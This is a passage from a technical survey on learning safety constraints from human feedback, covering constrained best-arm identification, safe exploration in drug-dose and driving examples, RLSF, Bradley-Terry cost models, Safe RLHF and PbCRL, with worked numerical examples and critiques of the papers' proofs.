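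The SafeQIL algorithm learns a Q-value for each action in each situation, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. The controller earns the normal task reward in situations that resemble the demonstrations and a safety reward of zero or less in unfamiliar ones. An action that leads from an unfamiliar situation back to a familiar one therefore has a higher value than one that leads further away. During training, SafeQIL also lowers the value of an unfamiliar action if that value exceeds an estimate taken from the most similar demonstrated situation.

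SafeQIL learns values that combine safety with the reward for a particular task. It is not designed to recover the constraint itself, so it loses some of the usefulness of a limit. If the goal changed from keeping speed to pulling over, the manufacturer would have to learn the values again, though it might be able to reuse the part that recognises familiar situations. That part also treats unfamiliar situations as probably unsafe, which is a reasonable precaution but is not based on anything passengers have said.

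### The case against hard limits

A limit may rule out every option. If the limit for A, B and C were 0.05, none of them would be feasible, while a penalty with a high weight would still select C, the least bad of the three. CoCoRL sometimes had this problem when its search found no controller inside a small safe set. It then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. Stopping there is safe in the simulator but may not be on a busy road.

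A manufacturer that uses limits therefore needs a rule for cases where no option is feasible. It could, for example, choose the option with the lowest constraint value. The search procedures in both driving studies do something similar. They rank controllers by their violations until enough of them are feasible, and then by reward.

A second objection to using a limit is that improvements below it count for nothing, while meeting it takes priority over any gain in reward. With a limit of 1, a controller with reward 6.01 and constraint value 0.99 beats one with reward 6 and constraint value 0.1. Most passengers would give up 0.01 minutes for a much more comfortable ride, and a penalty can express this preference.

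The problem is more serious if a single limit covers both comfort and safety. Suppose that in heavy traffic, one controller brakes hard twelve times per trip and never passes closely, while another never brakes hard but makes four close passes. With weights of 0.1 per hard brake and 0.2 per close pass, their constraint values are 1.2 and 0.8, so a limit between these values rejects the first controller and accepts the second. Yet the first may be braking hard to avoid close passes, which is worth some discomfort. It would be better to set a separate limit for dangerous events and treat discomfort as a penalty, with its weight tuned for each situation. If the weight is slightly wrong, the ride is a little too rough or too slow, but the car still stays within the safety limit.

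Limits can also be specified as badly as rewards. In the CoCoRL tests, a controller counts as safe if it collides in fewer than 5% of steps, which no manufacturer would accept. The 2022 simulator limits a total over the whole drive, which grows with the drive's length. A car that spends all twenty steps between lanes reaches a constraint value of 1 and just passes, but the same driving over forty steps reaches 2 and fails. A penalty handles longer drives better because the reward and the penalty both double, so the same weight still selects the same driving. Limits on the share of steps, like those in the CoCoRL tests, also avoid this problem.

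The scenarios that favour limits also assume that people's preferences stay the same when the surroundings change. Passengers may accept more hard braking in dense traffic than on an empty road. If so, τ has changed and the old limit is wrong. The car in the blocked-road scenario stopped because the features already included closeness to other cars. If cyclists had blocked the road and no feature recorded them, neither a limit nor a penalty would have stopped the car.

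Maximising reward under a limit tends to select options close to that limit, where small errors in φ matter most. Option B, with a constraint value of 0.9, would be infeasible if its true value were 12% higher, while C would remain feasible even if its value were nine times as high. A manufacturer can guard against such errors by setting the limit slightly stricter than passengers require, though this gives up some reward.

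## When the reward is unknown, trials must be safe or the limit is not linear

So far, the manufacturer has known every controller's reward and been free to show passengers bad controllers, and the limit has been a weighted sum of features. In many problems, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

### Two ways to rule out an option

Suppose the manufacturer wants the ride that passengers enjoy most, subject to a limit on motion sickness. Only passengers can report their enjoyment or sickness, so the manufacturer can no longer rule out a controller by calculating that its reward is too low. It must show either that the controller exceeds the limit or that passengers enjoy it less than another controller already shown to meet the limit. One of these may take far fewer trials to show than the other.

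Camilleri and colleagues built the algorithm BESIDE (Best Safe Arm Identification) around this choice. Each evaluation returns a noisy reading of the reward and of every constraint. The options people evaluate can differ from those on the list: passengers could judge single manoeuvres on a test track, for example, while the list contains complete controllers. BESIDE works in rounds and halves its error tolerance each time. A round has three phases:

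1. Choose an allocation that measures the constraint values accurately enough, and carry out the evaluations.
2. Estimate the constraint values and find the options that are certainly safe.
3. Make further evaluations to estimate how far each option's reward falls short of the best safe one.

In phase 1, the permitted error for an option grows with the option's distance from the nearest limit, its worst violation and its shortfall in reward. If any of these is large, BESIDE evaluates that option's constraints only a few times.

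In an example from the paper, the best option is safe by a wide margin. A second option has nearly the same reward but is very unsafe, and a third is barely unsafe but has a low reward. BESIDE rules out the second because it is unsafe and the third because its reward is low, so it never has to resolve the small difference in reward between the first two or determine whether the third is safe.

The two proofs also require different evaluations. To compare the rewards of two options, the learner needs an accurate estimate of their difference, so features with equal values in both don't matter. To compare one option with a limit, it needs an estimate of that option's whole constraint value. Camilleri and colleagues show the conflict with two candidates, (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5 + α), where α is small. The reward is the first feature, the constraint value is the second, and the limit lies halfway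 between the two constraint values. The best allocation for comparing the candidates puts almost all evaluations on the first feature, but the second candidate is ruled out by its second feature. To show this violation, that allocation requires about nine times as many evaluations as one designed to detect it when α = 0.01, and about eighty times as many when α = 0.001.

In simulations with up to 100 independent options, BESIDE needed as few as half the evaluations of a method that first determines which options are safe and then looks for the best of them. Camilleri and colleagues also tested a simplified version on 48,842 census records. The options were classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and each evaluation revealed the label of one record. The constraint limited the share of false positives among the positive predictions. This version needed about half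 as many labels as random selection to reach a given share.

### When each property needs its own test

BESIDE gets all its readings from one evaluation, but in Cai and Kandasamy's drug discovery problem, the laboratory tests each property separately. Their lower bound for independent options has the same form as the CBAI bound, 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) times a complexity, but their complexity depends on two costs for each option.

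The feasibility cost F is

- 1/(largest violation)² for an infeasible option,
- the sum of 1/distance² over all the limits for a feasible one.

The laboratory can reject an option by detecting only its easiest-to-detect violation, but it has to check every limit before accepting one. Accepting an option that is 0.2 away from each of three limits takes 3 × 25 = 75 evaluations, while rejecting an option that breaks one limit by 0.5 and another by 0.1 takes only 4.

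For an option with a lower reward than the best feasible option, the reward cost R is 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. R is infinite for an option with a higher reward, because the laboratory can rule it out only by showing that it violates a constraint. For the best feasible option itself, the gap is the difference from the second-best feasible option, and R is zero if no other option is feasible.

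The total complexity then has these parts:

- F for every option with a higher reward than the best feasible one,
- F + R for the best feasible option,
- R for every feasible option with a lower reward,
- the smaller of F and R for every infeasible option with a lower reward.

The CBAI bound for independent options is the special case with a known reward and a single limit. The finite reward terms are proportional to the variance of the reward readings, so they fall to zero when the reward is known, while the infinite ones stay infinite. The last two parts therefore vanish, and only F remains for the best feasible option. With a single limit, F is 1/distance² whether or not the option is feasible. This leaves the sum of 1/distance² over the best feasible option and those with a higher reward, which is H.

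In the earlier three-option problem, the rewards were 5, 4 and 3 and H was 26. If the laboratory has to measure the rewards with noise of variance 1, options 2 and 3 each add 1 to the complexity, which rises only to 28. If option 3 had a reward of 3.9 instead, nearly tying with option 2, each would add 100, and the complexity would be 226. The laboratory would then need at least 958 tests, compared with 110 if it knew the rewards.

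The number of limits also matters less when one evaluation covers them all. In the worst-case bound of Camilleri and colleagues, it appears only inside a logarithm. So a manufacturer with separate limits for braking, closeness and speed should ask passengers about all three after every ride, if the extra questions don't make the answers worse.

### Which test to run next

Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every reward and every constraint value. In each step, it tests the rewards of two options that could still have the highest reward. The first is the one with the highest estimated reward, and the second is the one with the highest upper limit among the rest. If it has not yet shown that these two are feasible, it also tests one constraint of each.

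It picks the constraint with the highest value of

estimate + √(2 log M / n),

where n is the number of tests of this constraint and M is the number of tests of all the option's constraints. This favours constraints that look violated, while the second term ensures that the algorithm doesn't neglect one after a few misleadingly good readings. If every option turns out to be infeasible, the algorithm reports that there is no answer.

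Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with simpler methods on three problems, each with five options and three constraints. The table gives the number of tests each method used relative to theirs, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | Settle feasibility first | Settle reward first | Run all tests of an option together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All better options are infeasible | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
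| All options are feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| A mixture | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

They describe their algorithm as only slightly worse than the best method on the first two problems. That is fair for the second, but on the first it needed 1.7 times as many tests as determining feasibility first. It does reasonably well on all three problems, which is useful because a laboratory does not know in advance which kind it has.

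The lower bound also assumes that the experimenter knows which limit each bad option violates. A real laboratory has to search for that limit, and Cai and Kandasamy leave open how many evaluations the search must take.

### The rheumatoid arthritis data

For their drug discovery test, Cai and Kandasamy used published results from a trial of secukinumab, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The options are four doses and a placebo. The aim is to find the most effective option with adverse events in fewer than 50% of patients and infections in fewer than 25%. The last column shows their formula applied to the trial's figures.

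| Dose | Effective | Adverse events | Infections | Cheapest proof | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 61.0% | 29.3% | too many adverse events | 83 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 61.2% | 18.4% | too many adverse events | 80 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 46.5% | 20.9% | within both limits | 1,411 |
| Placebo | 36.0% | 58.0% | 16.0% | less effective than 150 mg | 91 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 51.9% | 25.9% | less effective than 150 mg | 64 |

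The right answer is 150 mg. The complexity is about 1,730, which means at least 7,300 tests for δ = 0.05, and over 80% of that total comes from showing that 150 mg meets both limits. If the laboratory knew how effective each dose was, it could ignore the last two rows, but the bound would fall by only 9%, so nearly all the difficulty in this problem comes from the constraint.

These figures assume noise of variance 1, as the simulation does, but yes-or-no outcomes have a variance of at most 0.25, so a real trial would need roughly a quarter as many. The data are an odd choice for a method built on separate tests, because each patient who takes 150 mg provides all three outcomes at once. The simulation shows that the algorithm can handle realistic numbers, but not that separate testing would help in such a trial.

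### A fixed number of evaluations

With a fixed budget, the learner cannot wait until its confidence intervals separate. Bian and Tan instead direct each evaluation at the most plausible ways in which the current answer could be wrong. Their algorithm, BLFAIPS, repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Estimate the reward and constraint weights from the data so far, and find the option that would be best if the estimates were correct.
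2. Draw a random set of weights from those the data leave plausible, but only from those under which a different option is best.
3. Shift the allocation towards the options whose readings would best distinguish these weights from the estimates.
4. Choose the next option from this allocation, mixed with a share of G-allocation that shrinks over time. (The share is t^(−1/4) at step t, or 15% at step 2,000.)

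An option that is both infeasible and inferior is particularly hard to mistake for the best, because the learner would have to be wrong about both its reward and its constraint. Each evaluation measures both, so the evidence against the two errors adds up. If the tests were separate, the laboratory would gather only the cheaper kind of evidence.

In one of Bian and Tan's simulations, not knowing the reward makes the problem much harder. The best feasible option has a reward of 1, and another feasible option has a reward of 0.995. With noise of variance 1, telling these two apart has a complexity of about 440. If the rewards were known, the learner would only need to show that the first option is feasible and that one option with a higher reward isn't, and the complexity would be at most about 6.

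BLFAIPS was more accurate than the other practical methods in this simulation, which had a budget of 2,000 evaluations and was repeated 50 times. It also did best on a film-rating problem with 5,000 evaluations. The proof that its error probability shrinks at the best possible rate applies to very large budgets, so the simulations are more relevant to a manufacturer with a few hundred rides.

### When every trial must be safe

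If the trials take place on public roads, the manufacturer can't expose passengers to dangerous controllers, so it needs to start with one it knows is safe. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a doctor who wants to find the most effective of several drugs without giving any patient an unsafe dose. It assumes the doctor knows a safe starting dose for every drug and can raise the dose gradually.

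In their linear model, a drug's average effect and average toxicity are each proportional to its dose, at unknown rates. If toxicity rises by m per unit of dose and must not exceed τ, the highest safe dose is τ/m. The best drug is the one with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose.

The algorithm tests each drug at the highest dose it has shown to be safe. Enough readings at dose a determine the toxicity to within ε, so they determine m to within ε/a. The next dose is

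τ / (m̂ + ε/a),

which is safe even if the estimate m̂ is too low by the full error. The algorithm then halves ε and repeats. It drops a drug as soon as its greatest possible safe effect is below what another drug certainly achieves.

For example, let τ = 1 and m = 2, so that the highest safe dose is 0.5, and suppose the doctor starts at 0.1 with ε = 0.5. If the estimates are accurate, the doses rise from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.46. They rise slowly at first because a small dose has a small effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A reading at a fifth of the dose provides a twenty-fifth of the information about m.

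Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which contains the usual 1/gap² for each inferior drug plus terms for finding the highest safe doses. In their simulation with five drugs, these terms raise the sum in the bound from about 11 to 24. The bound holds even for a doctor who may use every safe dose from the start, and the algorithm matches it apart from logarithmic factors and an extra term for its cautious start. But the bound does not cover a doctor willing to use unsafe doses, which would give much clearer readings.

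### The price of safety

Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) make that comparison in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*. Their options share features, and the learner can apply each one at partial strength, as when a telecommunications company tests power settings on its base stations while keeping the service acceptable. They assume the learner knows one fraction of full strength that is safe for every option.

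The algorithm first tests all options at this fraction and uses the results to set a cautious maximum strength for each. It then searches for the best option using only these strengths. In a simulation with four options and three features, this algorithm and the same search without safety restrictions gave the following results.

| | Evaluations | Share that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety restrictions | 1,915 | 93.5% |
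| With safety restrictions | 4,254 | 0% |

Requiring safe trials therefore made the search 2.2 times as long. The most informative option was safe only up to half strength, where a reading provides a quarter of the information, so a factor of up to four would not have been surprising. The ratio is specific to this problem and would be higher with a stricter limit.

A manufacturer could use these methods if it could turn a controller down, for example by lowering its speed or increasing its following distance. It would also have to know a setting that is certainly safe, and discomfort would have to fall in proportion to the reduction. If it can't turn a controller down, the search may get stuck, as MaxRew-F did.

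Wang and colleagues also drop the assumption of proportionality. They require only that effect and toxicity never fall as the dose rises, and that toxicity rises by at most one unit per unit of dose. If the measured toxicity is 0.3 below the limit, the doctor can safely raise the dose by nearly 0.3. But safe doses alone may then not be enough to reject a drug, since its effect might still increase just below the limit. The algorithm therefore tests doses that exceed the limit by no more than a set allowance. A smaller allowance requires more trials, and the guarantee no longer holds if there is no allowance.

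In the paper's simulated drug trials, this algorithm needed about half as many evaluations as SafeOpt, an earlier method for safe trials. But the simulation isn't very realistic. Its formulas make every safe dose a negative number, which makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, and the best drug works almost equally well at any dose near the limit.

### When the answer is a mixture

Some decision-makers can combine options instead of choosing only one. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find the best combination when the constraints are known and the rewards aren't, which is the reverse of CBAI. The solution gives each option a share, such as half fish and half pasta for a week's meals.

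A known constraint can make the problem either harder or easier. Suppose a person would rate three dishes at 1, 0.6 and 0.5. Without constraints, the person only has to identify the favourite, and the complexity (the quantity that corresponds to H) is about 31. If a nutritional rule limits the favourite to half of all meals, the best plan fills the other half with the second-best dish, so the person also has to tell 0.6 from 0.5, and the complexity rises to about 406. If the ratings were 1, 0.9 and 0 and a rule banned the second dish, the complexity would fall from about 400 to 4, because the rule would remove the only close competitor.

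*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) extends this to constraints that the learner has to estimate. During the search, its algorithms treat a mixture as feasible if any plausible version of the constraints allows it, so that early errors don't exclude the best mixture. Safe trials require the opposite rule, which allows a mixture only if every plausible version does.

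LAGEX needs as few evaluations as possible when δ is very small. The bound for LATS is larger by a factor of one plus the ratio of the largest slack to the smallest. If the loosest limit leaves ten times as much room as the tightest, the factor is eleven. Both algorithms accept a mixture whose reward is within a set tolerance of the best.

### When the limit is not a weighted sum

ACOL's guarantee fails if the constraint isn't linear in the features, and collecting more data may not reveal the problem. Suppose controllers differ only in how harshly they brake, measured by x from 0 to 1, and the true constraint value is √x − 0.5. Controllers up to x = 0.25 are feasible. Evaluating the two extremes gives the most precise estimates for a linear model, and the constraint values there are −0.5 and 0.5. The straight line between them crosses zero at x = 0.5, so the manufacturer would accept every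 controller between 0.25 and 0.5, although passengers reject them all.

More evaluations at the extremes would only make the manufacturer more confident in the wrong line. If the true value were x² − 0.5, the same line would reject good controllers between 0.5 and about 0.71. If the line leads to recommending a bad controller, a few evaluations of that controller would expose the error. Wrongly rejecting good controllers is harder to notice, because nobody tests rejected controllers.

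If the manufacturer knows the shape of the curve, it can add √x as a feature and keep the linear model. Otherwise, it can use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes only that similar options have similar constraint values and estimates each option's value with a margin of error. This flexibility requires more readings. A linear model with three features and a constant has four unknown numbers. If discomfort can follow a different pattern at each of five levels of every feature, there are 5³ = 125 regions to explore, and readings in one region are of little use for predicting discomfort in distant ones.

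### Improvement times probability

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose what to evaluate next. Gelbart and colleagues, whose cookie example opened the subject, score each option by its expected improvement on the best feasible option found so far. An infeasible option improves nothing. If r⁺ is the best reward so far and R(x) is the unknown reward of option x, the improvement is max(0, R(x) − r⁺) if x is feasible and 0 otherwise. When the model treats reward and feasibility as independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

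score(x) = E[max(0, R(x) − r⁺)] × P(x is feasible).

If the reward is known, R(x) is just the number θᵀx and there is nothing to average in the first factor. The score becomes

score(x) = max(0, θᵀx − r⁺) × P(x is feasible),

or the gain in reward times the probability of feasibility. With several independent limits, the second factor is the product of their probabilities, so an option with a 90% chance of meeting each of three limits has a 73% chance of meeting them all.

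The four controllers from the first section have rewards of 6, 4, 3 and 1. Suppose the manufacturer knows that D is feasible and gives A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 50% and 60% of being feasible. Their scores are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the manufacturer evaluates B next. If B passes, r⁺ becomes 4, the scores of C and D are zero, and only A still has a positive score. The rule drops slower controllers for the same reason as ACOL, but it also accounts for how much faster the others are.

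The score has two weaknesses when the reward is known. It rates an option only by its chance of being the new best, so it never selects one just because it is informative about others. In the hundred-controller example, where evaluating the two extremes reveals the whole constraint, it would not select an extreme that was slow or almost certainly infeasible. It also gives no rule for stopping with a guaranteed error probability. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about SafeOpt, which also relies on a Gaussian process.

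The manufacturer can add a stopping rule, such as ending the search when every faster controller has less than a 1% chance of being feasible, but that probability would be only as reliable as the model used to estimate it.

### Many features, few that matter

A manufacturer might record fifty features of each drive when passengers care about only three. If it knows which three, it can delete the rest. Counting the constant, d then falls from 51 to 4, and the worst-case bound d/C² falls by a factor of about 13.

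A manufacturer that doesn't know which three features matter can't simply delete the others, since a wrong deletion makes the linear model wrong. The bounds of Camilleri and colleagues and of Bian and Tan don't shrink when most of the weights are zero. The manufacturer could use its first evaluations to find the features that matter, then run ACOL on those, but the guarantee would hold only if the first stage had kept every feature that affects the constraint. The manufacturer would also need new readings for the second stage, for the same reason that ACOL discards those from earlier rounds.

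## Learning limits from labels and comparisons of whole trajectories

ACOL and its relatives choose from a fixed list of controllers. A manufacturer that wants its car to react to traffic needs a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every situation the car may meet. There are too many candidates to list, since three steering commands and twenty time steps already allow about 3.5 billion different drives. The manufacturer has to train the policy by reinforcement learning and learn the limit from people's judgments of the drives the policy produces. Each drive is a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions.

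The usual model is again the CMDP. At step t the car is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The best policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ τ,

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. If the manufacturer knows c and τ, it can use a standard program such as PPO-Lagrangian, which maximises a penalised reward and keeps adjusting the penalty weight w to the average cost.

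Here the manufacturer knows the reward but not the cost. The cost can be any function of state and action, and researchers usually represent it with a neural network. The bounds from the earlier sections don't apply because they rely on estimating a short list of weights φ. The limit also restricts an average over drives rather than each drive, which causes much of the difficulty.

### Which moment made the drive unsafe

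A passenger who calls a drive unsafe is usually reacting to one or two moments, but a CMDP needs a cost for every step. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that each step is either safe, with cost 0, or unsafe, with cost 1. An evaluator watches the whole trajectory, then labels segments of it, marking a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the trajectory. The paper's method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), also assumes a known threshold, such as at most 40 unsafe steps per run.

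If pₜ is the model's probability that step t is safe, the probability of a "safe" label for a segment of k steps is the product p₁p₂…pₖ. This product is useless for training on long segments. With 500 steps and a probability of 0.9 for each, it is about 10⁻²³, so the model already predicts "unsafe" with near certainty and learns almost nothing from that label about which step was unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this product directly, the gradients either vanished or exploded.

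RLSF therefore copies each segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. In the formula, this replaces 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), the probability that every step is. Most of the copied "unsafe" labels are wrong, but only harmless steps are mislabeled, because unsafe steps never occur in safe segments. With enough data, the classifier's output for a step approaches the share of its appearances that were in safe segments, and RLSF counts the step as unsafe if this share is below one half.

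Whether that works depends on how common unsafe segments are. Suppose each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe. In segments of 100 steps, a harmless step has a 63% chance of being in an unsafe segment, so RLSF classifies it as unsafe. In segments of 20 steps, the chance is 17%, and RLSF correctly classifies the step as safe.

These mistakes make the policy too cautious but not unsafe. Since the cost learned by RLSF marks every unsafe step as unsafe, a policy that respects the limit under the learned cost also respects it under the true one. Chirra and colleagues' proof of this requires feedback that covers every situation and evaluators who never overlook anything. If evaluators overlook a certain kind of near miss more than half the time, it will appear mostly in segments labeled "safe", and RLSF will learn to treat it as safe.

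### Asking only about unfamiliar drives

A policy in training produces tens of thousands of trajectories, too many to label. RLSF shows the evaluator only those that contain a minimum number of new states. To decide what is new, it multiplies the description of a state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so that similar states usually get the same code. A state is new if its code has not appeared in any trajectory that the evaluator has already seen. (The printed algorithm has this test the wrong way round.)

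Queries become less frequent as the policy stabilizes, so the method needs no preset schedule. In one comparison, RLSF used about 1,950 queries on average and learned better than rules that chose trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty with a budget of 2,000, though each method was run only three times.

Unlike ACOL, this rule ignores the reward when it selects a query. The reward still affects which drives are judged, because a policy that seeks reward rarely produces slow and pointless ones. The drawback is that the policy also avoids situations where the learned cost is too high, so no new feedback arrives to correct the error. Underestimates do get corrected, because the policy enters those situations and the evaluator objects. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is why their policies became overly cautious when the program kept only recent feedback.

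### Labels for runs and labels for steps

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robot tasks, mostly from the Safety Gymnasium collection. A script computed all the labels from the true cost. The table compares RLSF's average reward with that of the best PPO-Lagrangian run, which had access to the true cost.

| Task | One label covers | Trajectories shown | Reward, with RLSF / with known cost | Violations with RLSF |
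|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (point robot) | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% of steps |
| Circle (car robot) | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% of steps |
| Walker | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% of steps |
| Goal (point robot) | 1 step | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 per run, limit 40 |
| Push (point robot) | 1 step | 6,409 | 2.7 / 6.0 | 30.5 per run, limit 35 |

In the first three tasks, the robot must stay inside an area or below a speed limit, and a few thousand labels on whole runs were enough. The last two tasks have small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly. For these, RLSF needed a label for every step, or up to 7.9 million labels for the Goal task. At one second per label, the labeling would take about 2,200 hours.

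The driving tests also used labels for single steps. They used Lindner and colleagues' simulator, with traffic the car had to react to and an added scenario in which it overtakes on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Policies trained with RLSF broke the limits about as rarely as those trained with PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost. For the blocked road, the script labeled about 6,200 drives of up to 100 steps each, or up to 624,000 steps in total. Longer segments would not have worked, because an untrained policy drives so badly that almost every segment would be unsafe. The method can learn from labels for whole trajectories, but the driving results don't demonstrate this.

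A result from Chirra and colleagues supports storing preferences as limits. They used the cost learned with a simple point robot to train a four-legged robot without new feedback. In the Goal task, the four-legged robot earned a reward of 1.20 with 37.3 violations per run, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 for a robot trained on the true cost. For this transfer, the cost model had to exclude everything that described the robot's own body.

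### Comparing two drives

People often find it easier to say which of two drives felt safer than to judge one by itself. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into costs. If two drives have total costs C₁ and C₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first drive is 50% when the two drives have equal costs and 88% when the first drive's cost is 2 lower. Training adjusts the cost function until these probabilities fit the answers as well as possible.

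Only the difference between the costs appears in the formula, so adding the same constant to the cost of every drive does not change the predicted preferences. Controllers A, B, C and D from the first section had constraint values of 1.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0. According to the model, people prefer D to A 80% of the time whether the limit is 1, which makes B, C and D acceptable, or 0.5, which makes only D acceptable. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two limits, however many are collected.

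Comparisons put drives in order, but to locate the limit, someone has to label individual drives as safe or unsafe. The same model can treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary drive that lies exactly on the limit and has a cost of zero. The probability that a person calls a drive with cost C safe is then 1/(1 + exp(C)). Unlike RLSF, this approach doesn't require the manufacturer to know τ.

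### A separate cost for language-model answers

This combination of comparisons and labels comes from work on language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model to be helpful without giving harmful answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asks people which of two answers they prefer and learns a single reward. But if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so it is unclear which an annotator should prefer.

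Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model with its limit at zero.

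They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. As with the random mixtures of controllers, the average can meet the limit while some answers far exceed it.

During training, the program adjusts the penalty weight w as PPO-Lagrangian does, so nobody has to guess it. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found the answers of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, more helpful and less harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the costs of its answers to provocative prompts also fell, but a learned cost model assigned those costs, so this is weaker evidence than the human verdicts.

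*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the published cost model of Dai and colleagues to measure harm when training a different language model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends their training method to models that also process images.

### A correct ranking with the wrong average

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that a cost model can rank and classify every drive correctly and still accept an unsafe policy. The invented example below shows five drives by one policy, with costs measured from the limit.

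| | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 | Drive 4 | Drive 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +20 | +2 |
| Learned cost | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +3 | −1.4 |

Both rows have the same order and signs. The true average is above the limit, but the learned average is well below it, so training would accept the policy.

Li and colleagues argue that real costs often look like the upper row. A robot that hits one obstacle tends to get into further trouble, so a few runs collect very high costs and give the distribution a heavy tail. Costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model tend to be distributed more symmetrically, so they underestimate the average.

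The answers contain little information about the size of the tail. If people always choose the drive with the lower cost, as the simulated annotators of Li and colleagues do, comparisons reveal only the order. Real people make mistakes, and the model uses the frequency of those mistakes to estimate the size of a difference. But under the model, a difference of 10 produces one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 20 produces one in about 485 million, so nobody could tell these differences apart by comparing the two drives directly. Measuring them would require a series of drives in between, each only slightly worse than the last. Safety labels don't help either, because +3 and +20 are both labeled unsafe.

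The difficulty comes from placing the limit on an average. A manufacturer that instead required at least 95% of drives to be acceptable would only need to count labels. Li and colleagues keep the average, as is standard in CMDPs, and change how the cost model learns.

### The dead zone

Their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), pushes unsafe drives further from the limit. In the ordinary model, the probability of the label "unsafe" is 1/(1 + exp(−C)). PbCRL replaces it, for drives that people have labelled unsafe, with

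1 / (1 + exp(m − C)),

where m is a positive number. A drive now has to reach a cost of m, not zero, before the model considers the label "unsafe" more likely than not. Li and colleagues call the range from 0 to m the dead zone. For an unsafe drive with a current cost of 1, a dead zone of 1 nearly doubles the upward push in each training step, from 0.27 to 0.5.

They prove that, from the same starting point, an unsafe drive has a higher learned cost at every later training step with the dead zone than without it. High costs therefore become more likely, and they conclude that the dead zone guarantees recovery of the heavy tail.

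The proof does not support that conclusion, because it compares two learned costs with each other and never with the true cost. The theorem would still hold if every unsafe drive were only slightly over the limit, and the dead zone would then move the learned costs away from the true cost. "A heavier tail than before" is also a weak property, since shifting a bell curve to the right is enough to produce one.

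The proof's own assumptions in fact imply something close to a shift. It treats the cost of each unsafe drive as a separate number that grows in small steps of size η:

- without the dead zone, C increases by η/(1 + exp(C)),
- with it, C increases by η/(1 + exp(C − m)).

With the dead zone, C − m follows the same rule as C does without it, but starts lower. Growth slows as the number rises, so the effect of the lower start fades and the gap between the two costs approaches m. The dead zone therefore eventually adds nearly the same amount to the cost of every unsafe drive, whether it involved one collision or fifty. In the example above, a dead zone of 1 would raise the cost of drive 5 from 3 to at most 4 and the average from −1.4 to at most −1.2, so the policy would still pass. Rejecting it would take a dead zone of more than 7.

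A real cost model is a neural network that also learns from the comparisons, so the dead zone may stretch its costs in ways this calculation leaves out. Experiments would have to test whether it does. Li and colleagues also prove that the whole training procedure converges to a policy that is locally optimal for the learned limit, but that limit may differ from the true one.

### Variance and the two training stages

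PbCRL also rewards the cost model for giving different drives different costs. The extra term in the training loss is

−ζ · Var(C) / H,

where Var(C) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of drives, H is the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how evenly they are divided) and ζ is a small weight. If all drives have nearly the same cost, the policy gets little guidance on how to become safer. The mathematical argument for the term is modest: a higher variance raises an upper bound on the strength of this guidance, not the guidance itself.

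In the Goal task, the term mainly improved the reward. With ζ = 0.001, the final policy had a reward of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5. Without the term, the reward was 20.7 at nearly the same cost. With ζ = 0.01, training became unstable and the reward fell to 6.5.

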